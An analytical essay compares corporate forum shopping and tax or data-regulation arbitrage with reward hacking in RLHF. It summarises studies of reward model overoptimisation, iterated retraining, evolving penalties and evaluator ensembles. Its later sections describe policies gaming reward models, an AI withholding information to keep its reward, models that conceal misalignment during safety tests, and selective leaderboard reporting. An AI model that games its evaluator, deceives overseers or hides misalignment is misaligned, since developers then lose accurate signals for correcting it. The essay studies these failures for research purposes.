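The pattern is different for new companies. Analysis Group puts Delaware's share of sizeable stock market debuts at 77 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Weighted by value, its 2026 share was only 7 percent, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. *DExit* (2026) gives another count, in which Delaware's share of debuts was just under 62 percent in 2025, down from more than 80 percent in the three previous years. The size of the 2025 dip therefore depends on which companies are counted.

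Private companies provide about two-thirds of Delaware's revenue from charters, and they were not leaving. Verstein (2026), in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, found that about 30 percent more corporations formed in Delaware in 2025 than in 2024, while the national total stayed flat. The increase cannot be credited to the amendments, because it began before the legislature announced them. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), Delaware remains dominant because the market is splitting into segments. The figures are consistent with this view, since some controlled companies are going to Texas or Nevada while most others stay.

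A few dozen departures, and the fear of more, led Delaware to change the law for all its corporations, including those that had never considered moving. The court had adapted to a shareholder with unusual influence, and the legislature then restricted its power to do so. A state that annoys companies loses revenue, and its legislature can overrule the judges responsible, whereas a Texas judge who annoys patent owners loses some of her docket.

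### Ireland and the European data regulators

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets the same basic privacy rules in every member state, so a company gains little by looking for a weaker statute. It can still look for a weaker enforcer. When a company handles personal data in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the investigation. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

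Their presence in Ireland is weak evidence that they chose it for its regulator, because the country also offered low corporate taxes and English-speaking staff. Facebook's conduct just before the GDPR took effect is stronger evidence. Pollman recounts that Facebook had managed the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office, then changed its terms so that its American headquarters, under less strict privacy laws, would handle the data instead. Facebook could not avoid the GDPR this way for its European users, because the regulation also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

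The GDPR limits the lead authority's power over cross-border cases. Before deciding one, the lead authority must send a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities sit. The board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its first deadline. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's.

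The board has used this power to raise penalties sharply. The Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. After the board's ruling in 2021, the fine was €225 million. In 2023, the Irish authority proposed no fine for Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States, but the board insisted on one, and the Irish authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion. In two other cases, the board rejected Meta's legal basis for personalized advertising, which the Irish authority had accepted.

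The large companies have stayed in Ireland, so the board's rulings have reduced the advantage of being based there more than they have changed where companies locate. The remaining advantage is mostly delay, because the board can't correct a lead authority's decision until the authority has drafted one. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the fine. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the board can also order a lead authority to investigate more widely, which Ireland had contested. Later that year the EU adopted a regulation that gives lead authorities 15 months for most cross-border cases and up to 12 more for complicated ones, but it applies only from April 2027.

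In the AI industry, OpenAI gained a single lead data protection authority in the EU by making its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data in February 2024. When the Italian authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act against it separately. The Italian authority finished its own investigation in December 2024 and sent the file to the Irish authority. OpenAI may have wanted a European office anyway, so the benefit doesn't establish why it made the change.

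Some newer EU laws stop the largest companies from choosing their enforcer. The European Commission supervises the biggest online platforms under the Digital Services Act and providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, so such a company could not change its supervisor for those duties by moving from Dublin to Paris.

### Treaty shopping and the principal purpose test

Countries sign tax treaties so that the same income isn't taxed twice. These treaties often reduce the tax that a country withholds from dividends, interest or royalties going abroad. Treaty shopping means routing income through a country with a good treaty to get its benefits.

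Suppose a country withholds 20 percent of dividends paid abroad, but only 5 percent if they go to a company in a treaty partner. A parent company in a third country that is due €100 million from its subsidiary would lose €20 million. If it owns the subsidiary through a holding company in the partner country, it loses only €5 million, provided that the partner does not tax the money as it passes through. The holding company may consist of little more than an address and a few directors, so the parent keeps most of the €15 million it saves in tax.

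Since 2017, about a hundred countries and territories have signed a convention that amends many of their tax treaties at once. Its main anti-abuse rule is the principal purpose test. Tax authorities can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would fit the treaty's object and purpose. The United States did not sign. Its treaties mostly rely on detailed rules about who owns the company and what business it does, which are easier to predict and plan around.

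India's experience suggests that when a popular route closes, investors may move to another. Investors used to avoid Indian tax on capital gains by holding Indian shares through companies in Mauritius. In 2016 the two countries agreed to phase out this benefit for shares bought from April 2017, and India changed its treaty with Singapore to match. According to Indian government figures, direct investment from Mauritius fell from about $16 billion in the year to March 2018 to about $8 billion in the next, while investment from Singapore rose from about $12 billion to $16 billion.

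Even if all of the increase from Singapore had come from investors leaving Mauritius, it would account for only half of the decline. Singapore's treaty also changed, so those investors could not have kept the old benefit by moving there. A change of address can therefore look like displacement in the statistics even though the tax advantage is gone. But a single large deal can distort one year's figures. And because India changed specific treaty terms, this case can't be used to judge the principal purpose test itself.

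### The global minimum tax

Apple used differences between Irish and American law to keep billions in profits largely untaxed. Pollman notes that when Ireland tightened its rules, Apple moved the arrangement to Jersey, an island in the English Channel. Any country that tightens its rules alone faces the same problem, because companies can move their arrangements elsewhere. The global minimum tax, which most of the world's governments agreed on in October 2021, is designed so that a tax haven gains nothing by staying out.

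The global minimum tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15 percent in each country where they operate. If a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it owes another €10 million, leaving aside an allowance for local wages and equipment. The country where the group earned the profit can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

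Moving the profit from a country with a 25 percent rate to the low-tax country used to save the group €20 million. Under the minimum tax, it saves €10 million. The reform should therefore reduce profit shifting without ending it. Some havens have also raised their rates. Ireland introduced a 15 percent minimum for large groups in 2024, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent in 2025.

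American groups then obtained an exemption. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exclude groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on the grounds that the United States already taxes foreign profits robustly enough, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains. The 147 members of the wider negotiating group adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. It covers financial years from the start of 2026, and the United States was the only country that qualified when they announced it, according to RSM, an accounting network.

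The American tax on foreign profits generally lets a company combine its results from different countries, so a group that pays high taxes in Germany can use them to offset low taxes elsewhere. In the example above, if the low-tax country has no domestic top-up tax, an American group might owe nothing extra on its €100 million, while a French competitor there would owe €10 million. Tax differences that used to depend on where a group earned its profits now depend partly on the nationality of its parent company.

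Domestic top-up taxes limit this advantage, because American groups still have to pay them. These groups also fall under the full rules for 2024 and 2025, according to Grant Thornton, another accounting firm. A haven that hosts American groups can now either collect the €10 million itself or forgo it to keep them. Before the exemption, another government would have collected the money if the haven had not.

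In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges call the result fragmented and flawed but prefer it to abandoning the tax. Their view seems fair, given how many countries have already adopted domestic top-up taxes. The arrangement may change. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026), other countries can apply for the same treatment, and the negotiators will reassess it by 2029.

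The same package treats some tax incentives more generously, including those tied to real activity in a country. Governments that can no longer attract large groups with a 5 percent rate may offer these instead. They would still be competing for companies, but a company would have to bring jobs or equipment to benefit, which costs more than renting an address. There is little evidence yet of how companies have responded, because the first returns under the minimum tax, for 2024, fell due only in mid-2026.

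### General anti-avoidance rules

Specific rules are easy to plan around because they must draw a line somewhere. In 2004 Congress chose to keep treating a company that reincorporated abroad as American if the same shareholders still owned at least 80 percent of it. Fleischer reports that bankers were soon pitching deals that would shift 21 percent of the ownership to a private equity fund.

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority or court disregard a transaction that satisfies every specific rule but serves mainly to avoid tax. The principal purpose test does this for treaties. Canada, Australia and Germany had general rules by 2010, Britain enacted one in 2013, and the EU has required all its members to have one for corporate tax since 2019. American courts developed a similar doctrine from cases like Evelyn Gregory's, requiring a transaction to have economic substance apart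 from its tax effects, and Congress put it into statute in 2010.

The legal scholar David Weisbach made the main argument for such rules in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Lawmakers usually save effort by writing precise rules for common transactions and ignoring rare ones. This fails in tax because a rare transaction that the rules treat too generously will quickly become common. If lawmakers have only precise rules, they must try to foresee every odd case, and the code becomes very complicated. Adding a general standard lets them keep the rules simple and leave the odd cases to a judge.

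The usual objection is that such a standard makes the law less certain. An honest company may drop a useful deal, or pay for a lot of legal advice, because it can't tell how a judge will see its motives. Weisbach gives this objection less weight than most tax lawyers do. He argues that tax planning produces nothing of value for society, so little is lost if uncertainty discourages it. This is persuasive for schemes whose only purpose is to save tax. It is less persuasive for ordinary business deals near the line, because a company has to decide which side of the line a deal falls on before any judge does.

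How much a general rule deters depends on the penalty. Suppose a scheme saves €10 million in tax and costs €1 million to set up. If a company that loses in court only has to pay the tax it originally owed, the scheme is worth trying as long as the chance of losing is below 90 percent. A penalty of 40 percent of the tax lowers that threshold to about 64 percent. Many schemes are never audited, so some would still be profitable even if a judge recognised every scheme that reached her court.

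Fleischer also doubts that broad standards have worked well. He reports that a 1995 American regulation against abuse of partnerships is widely thought to have failed. One tax lawyer told him that responsible practitioners already apply such a rule in their heads, which suggests that it changes little for them. He is more impressed by a broad rule with a definite test. In the 1970s and early 1980s, doctors and lawyers bought shares in ventures such as alpaca farms for the paper losses, which reduced the tax on their salaries. Congress then stopped people from deducting these losses from other income unless they took an active part in the business. A busy surgeon could still avoid the tax legally, but only by spending time working on the farm.

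General rules also leave companies free to choose a country. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered Cadbury Schweppes, a British company with subsidiaries in Dublin that paid tax at 10 percent. The court held that setting up in another member state to benefit from a lower rate was not in itself abuse, and that Britain could tax the subsidiaries' profits only if the arrangement was wholly artificial. A company that hires staff and does real business in Dublin keeps the lower rate, whatever its motive for going there. Anti-avoidance rules therefore make companies move some activity along with their address, and companies will stay at home if the move costs more than the tax it saves.

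### Common rules as a remedy

The usual remedy for differences between countries' rules is harmonization, or giving them the same rules. That may not be enough, because companies could still choose who would enforce the GDPR against them. The minimum tax goes further by letting other countries collect the tax that a haven does not. But it depends on governments continuing to agree, and the United States had enough bargaining power to obtain an exemption.

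Fleischer accepts that common rules reduce arbitrage between jurisdictions but warns against making different fields of law use the same definitions. If tax and accounting rules treated a transaction identically, a company could no longer report high profits to investors and low ones to the tax office. But it might choose a worse business structure to save tax, and its accounts would become less useful to investors.

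He cites a proposal by Mitchell Kane and Edward Rock to separate a company's choice of company law from its choice of tax law, which are now made together. A company could still incorporate anywhere, but its tax residence would be where it really has its headquarters. It could then choose Delaware or Bermuda for the quality of its company law without changing its tax bill, and it would have to move its managers to change its tax residence.

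## What happens when a reward model is retrained against the model that games it

Unlike a company, which can move its charter to a state whose laws it prefers, a language model in training can't choose its reward model. But its outputs can affect how it is scored later, because developers often retrain the reward model on the latest ones. Researchers can study this process more precisely than forum shopping, because they can fix in advance what counts as a good answer and then measure whether the language model's answers get better or worse by that standard as the reward model changes.

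### The training loop

Developers usually start with a language model that they have already trained on examples of good answers. It writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. The reward model is typically another language model, altered to output a single number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

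P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The developers then use the scores to get higher-scoring answers from the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, they change the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

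As a policy is optimized against a reward model, its answers drift away from the kind the reward model was trained on. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimized policy gives every answer the same probability as the initial policy and grows as the two diverge. Many developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. They can also collect comparisons of the new answers, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again.

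### Why true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model. They could then optimize against a small model and check the true score at every stage.

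They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. If the initial policy's average true score is zero, the true score R after optimization follows these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α means a larger gain from optimization, and a higher β means the gain erodes faster. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

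If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its peak at d = 2 and loses the whole gain at d = 4. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 150 answers per prompt and the gain is gone at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can drift much further because each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

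Random error in the reward model explains why the true score rises more slowly than the measured one. The answer with the highest measured score got that score partly through quality and partly through luck. If errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the increase in the measured score comes from better quality. Quality still rises, so random error alone would not make it fall.

For the true score to fall, the policy has to reach answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may have learned to favour length. Past a certain point, extra text makes an answer worse, but the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error causes most of the decline. Larger reward models had a lower β, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty had much the same effect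 as stopping early, and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy.

More data helps only slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data-imposed limit by only about 40 percent. Letting the policy drift beyond that limit adds no gain and risks overoptimization. They compare the problem to picking the best of many draws from a bell curve with imperfect information, which is also how a plaintiff gains from a choice of forums.

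### What repeated retraining achieves

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Retraining doesn't reduce the random errors that lower α.

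Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled answers to 1,000 prompts per round. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

Overoptimization shrank over successive rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained in every version. In the first round, the true score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point if the researchers restarted the policy from its initial state each time.

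The reward model did best when it was trained on the comparisons from all rounds together. This could be because the data still included evidence about old exploits or because there was more of it. Training on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the evidence about old exploits.

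The policy's starting point mattered too. Restarting every round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards anything useful the policy has learned. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy did not recover from overoptimization. Its average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Long optimization had made its answers less varied, so further training had little to select from. Starting from a point between a round's initial and final parameters worked better on average, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

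A better evaluator can therefore fail to correct a policy that has already learned to game the old one. Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to settle. Wolf and colleagues would call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimized against it produced the same reward model again. Known proofs that retraining reaches a stable reward model require that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning often violates this condition.

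These experiments favour retraining in one respect, because the simulated judge's labels are correct by definition. A person can make the same mistake as the reward model, as the evaluator watching the simulated hand through a camera did. New labels from that person would confirm the error. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their formulas may fail for policies that can do so.

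### Retraining on known exploits

Developers who know how a policy games their reward model can train the reward model against those tricks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues at the healthcare company Sword Health tried this with a much larger policy, of 35 billion parameters, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained the policy to reply to people in counselling conversations. Their reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. To detect gaming, they used a separate benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

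During training against the original reward model, the reward kept rising, but the benchmark rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent. In a similar experiment on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A language model had listed 20 such habits in the counselling replies. The researchers used the list to build about 15,000 new training pairs. Each pair contained two replies to the same conversation, a high-scoring one that showed none of the habits and another that showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

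A new policy gamed the retrained reward model as well. The benchmark rating again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The new reward model was 78.61 percent accurate on a test set of human preferences, compared with 78.48 percent for the old one. That test measures how often a reward model ranks a given pair of answers correctly. It is a much poorer guide to the errors that a policy will find after it generates thousands of answers and training reinforces those with the highest scores.

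Baldo and colleagues describe the new exploits as mostly different from the old ones, and some clearly were. The original list contained many forms of padding, while the new one included replies as short as "Night." The extra training pairs may have overcorrected, though the researchers did not test this. But at least five of the 15 new exploits closely resemble old ones, such as asking several questions at once or repeating what the patient just said. The lists count types of exploit rather than how often the policy used them, so it is impossible to tell from them whether total gaming fell.

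Giving the reward model more of each conversation did not prevent gaming either. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply along with the earlier ones, so it could have penalized repetition, such as a fourth reply beginning with "Okay". The rating still declined as the reward rose, and the policy developed many of the same habits.

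### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward while the policy was still training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty to a list, described precisely enough to check on a single answer. A smaller language model then checks every answer against the whole list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the answers triggers it.

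| Task and scale | Reward | Best rating during training | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Short stories, 0 to 100 | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Short stories, 0 to 100 | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the final counselling rating by 0.43 points. With them, the rating fell 0.12 points from its peak instead of 0.32. Some decline would appear even without gaming, because the highest of many noisy ratings is partly luck. The same language model wrote the penalties and rated the conversations, which could have favoured the new method, but the gaps were at least as large when two other models rated the same conversations.

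Some exploits persisted despite the penalties. At the end of training, the average reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits, compared with more than four without penalties. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones, including stacked questions and empty opening phrases, continued at a low rate. The method can respond to a habit only after it has appeared in several answers, so "Okay" openings spread as quickly as before until a penalty covered them.

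The researchers retrained the reward model once and then left it unchanged for 200 steps, while the list of written penalties could change 40 times in the same period. The penalties may have done better because they adapted more often, so it is too early to conclude that they are better than retraining. A reward model retrained every few steps might do as well, although it would cost far more.

### How a policy steers its evaluator

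Like a company that settles selectively, a policy influences what its evaluator learns. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze how this affects training by treating the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ, and the follower is the reward model, with parameters φ that developers fit to the policy's answers.

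Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's answers. The reward that the policy will eventually receive is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, a small change in θ affects it as follows:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The rest, the steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's parameters on the reward by the effect of the policy on those parameters. If L is the reward model's training loss, the second effect is dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹(∂²L/∂φ∂θ). Standard training leaves out the steering term even when developers retrain the reward model regularly.

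Gauthier and colleagues argue that including the term for the policy's influence on the retrained reward model should usually make the policy better, provided that the labels for retraining are accurate. Suppose an answer scores 8 but deserves 5. Standard training makes such answers more common. But once they enter the training data, their score will fall towards 5, so an optimizer that anticipates the retraining has less reason to favour them. The risk is that a policy that takes account of its influence could also use it to corrupt the evaluator.

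In a simplified version of the steering term, the correction for each answer is −(r − U)‖∇r‖², where r is the answer's current score, U is its true value and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily retraining can change the score. The correction therefore lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. But if people mislabel certain answers, U is in effect their mistaken judgment, and the correction would favour answers that fool them.

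Without the steering term, training can end in "alignment collapse". The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers that the reward model has not been trained on and also scores wrongly.

One proof shows how retraining can fail for a very simple reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The policy gives the answer with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for extreme answers. That answer always lies in the direction of the current weights. Retraining on it can change the size of the weights but not their direction, because the data contain nothing in any other direction. If the initial weights point slightly away from what people want, the policy never finds the answer they want. Under the conditions of the proof, it even goes past the best answer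 in its own direction. This is an extreme case, since real policies vary their answers and so give the reward model more to learn from.

Collapse is also much more likely when the reward model is weak and is retrained only on recent data. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training drifted away from the best answer. When the researchers increased the network's two layers from 32 units each to 256, the problem largely disappeared. Keeping all past data also let standard training come close to the best answer, which fits what Wolf and colleagues found about pooling comparisons from every round.

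The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds a correction for steering to the policy's objective. Computing the correction exactly would require inverting a matrix that is far too large in modern reward models, and a simplified version requires the true value of each answer, which developers don't know. A third version estimates how overrated an answer is from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. If that update lowered the score for a kind of answer, the correction discourages the policy from giving answers of that kind.

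Gauthier and colleagues tested the remedy on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model to simulate human preferences. They compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the simplified correction beat standard training on 63.22 percent of questions. Some of that advantage may come from extra information, because the correction used the simulated preferences to select answers for the language model to learn from, and standard training did not.

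The version that developers could use in practice gave the better answer on 242 questions and the worse one on 201, a win rate of 54.63 percent excluding the 374 ties. This is a small improvement from a single training run. The theory also assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit to its data. In the neural network simulation, that assumption failed at all 81 points where the researchers checked it, although the simplified correction usually still pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the full matrix.

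### Several reward models at once

Developers can also use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. An answer that exploits an error in one model then gains little unless the others make the same error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it, because some exploits fooled every member. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the long initial stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in the final stage.

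Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. Suppose an ensemble has J members, each with an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is:

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging J equally noisy reward models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ gives the same variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten reward models reduce variance only as much as 2.7 independent ones would, and an unlimited number only as much as 3.3.

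Selection makes the remaining error more harmful. If a policy writes K answers and the ensemble picks one, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the ensemble overrates that answer grows with √(log K). In the example above, using ten reward models instead of one would reduce the bound to about 61 percent of its original value. But increasing the number of answers from 10 to about 500 raises the bound by roughly 64 percent, back to its level with one reward model and 10 answers.

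In a related result, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging reward models helps, for example when they come from different training runs. Averaging can remove chance differences between the runs, but not a bias that all the models learned from the same preference data.

An experiment with more varied evaluators still ended in gaming. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined judgments from four language models by different developers, including the model being trained. The reward became smoother, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first. With longer training, the combined score kept rising while accuracy fell.

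Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the reward models from successive rounds of retraining. With their small reward models, this did no better than using the latest one alone. With models of 160 million parameters, averaging came close by the fourth round to the results of pooling all the data. Averaging requires running every earlier reward model during training, so pooling the data may be simpler.

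Developers can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement within the ensemble. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores match those that accurate reward models would give if long answers really were better. To detect the error, developers need outside evidence, such as ratings from a stronger judge. But that judge also makes mistakes, and when developers measure the ensemble against it, those mistakes look like errors that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside checks whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate language model.

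## Where courts and reward models are alike and where they differ

Developers can add an outside check because they control the whole training process, including the reward model, the policy's starting point and the data for retraining. Nobody has that much control over a lawsuit. The table compares the four ways of influencing an adjudicator who adapts with their closest counterparts in AI.

| What a party influences | In court | In AI | How well they match |
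|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | A lawyer tailors a brief to the judge | A policy's answers exploit a reward model's quirks | Closely |
| Which cases the evaluator learns from | A company settles the cases it expects to lose | A policy's answers become the data for retraining | Closely in effect, less so in purpose |
| Who decides | A plaintiff files in a division with one judge | A developer chooses which tests to face or report | Only outside training |
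| What the evaluator gains | A judge shapes procedure to attract patent suits | A reward model gains nothing, though a leaderboard's operators might | Not in training |

### Quirks and retraining data

A lawyer may flatter a judge by quoting her, and a policy may open every reply with "Okay". Both benefit from something unrelated to the merits. But the lawyer studies the judge's rulings and forms a theory about her, while the policy produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. A flaw in the evaluator therefore has no effect until the policy happens to produce an answer that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports on training a small language model against seven language-model judges to see which flaws it would end up exploiting. Before this training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, fitted any of 14 families of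 exploit.

Such a rare exploit can still spread because the training method compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a credit of about 2.6. If it accepts seven, each of those gets about 0.4. On a hard prompt, where honest attempts fail, an exploit may be the only answer the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. Similarly, a lawyer with a weak case has the most to gain from a judge's quirks.

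Selective settlement and the steering of retraining data differ more in purpose. A company that settles its weak cases has worked out how an unfavourable precedent would hurt it. A policy can steer its retraining data without such a plan, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that reward hacking requires neither deception nor intent to evade evaluation. Ordinary training leaves out the steering term, so any influence the policy has on its future reward model is a side effect. The policy can still mislead the reward model, but it won't hide evidence or resist correction as a company might.

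That could change with more capable systems. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a robot that predicts people will rewrite its reward and withholds information to preserve the original one. Such a robot would be much closer to a company that settles to keep a legal question away from a judge. This scenario is less hypothetical than it was in 2018, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed their misalignment.

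### Developers who choose their evaluations

A policy can't choose its reward model, but its developers can choose which evaluations of the finished product the public sees. They often publish their own results selectively, according to *GardenBench* (2026). This can be more effective than forum shopping, because a developer can run twenty tests and publish the best five after seeing the results. A plaintiff has to choose a court before she knows how it will rule, so errors in her estimate reduce what she gains.

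The clearest example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a lead that size normally means people prefer the model in about 64 percent of comparisons.

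Some of that gain can be legitimate, since a developer who tests ten versions may find one that is better. But the researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and concluded that doing so can give an advantage even when the versions are identical. In that case the whole gain is luck, and the same model would probably score lower if people voted on it again. The Alabama lawyers who dropped their cases and hoped for another judge similarly wanted a second chance, although Chatbot Arena's policy permitted developers to test multiple versions.

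Forum selling requires an evaluator that benefits from being chosen. A reward model doesn't benefit, but the operators of a leaderboard may need well-known models to attract visitors, which would give them a reason to accommodate the largest developers. Private testing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it.

Developers might also get to choose which law their systems follow. Kolt and colleagues survey ways of designing AI systems to comply with the law, but leave open whose law that should be. The options include the law of the country where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is. A rule based on servers would be easy to game, because a company can rent servers in a country with lenient laws. They also mention a rule based on the people the system affects, which would be much harder to game because the developer can't move them.

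### What makes courts harder or easier to game

In court, the other side has a strong incentive to expose a misleading argument. Ordinary training has no such opponent. Its nearest equivalent is the language model that Baldo and colleagues used to look for bad habits in high-scoring replies, which did reduce gaming. An opponent mainly makes it harder to game courts with tailored arguments. She can do less about the choice of court, since the judge whom the plaintiff chose usually decides whether to transfer the case. She is also unlikely to prevent a selective settlement, since she is the one who accepts the money. Her presence even creates an opportunity for gaming that a policy in ordinary training doesn't have. *LegalSim* (2025), a study of AI agents in simulated litigation, warns that agents can use gaps in procedure to impose cost and delay on the other side.

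Judges often publish reasons for their decisions, while a reward model typically outputs only a number. Kolt and colleagues value published reasons because they let others oversee a decision-maker who has broad discretion. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, is less confident, because a judge can pick the result she wants and justify it afterwards. He suggests that an AI model trained on the relevant precedents could check whether her ruling plausibly follows from them. Published reasons make courts harder to game when they expose a bad argument to criticism, but lawyers can also learn from them what persuades a particular judge. Published reasons offer little protection against the procedural rulings that attracted patent owners to Texas, many of which needed no long explanation.

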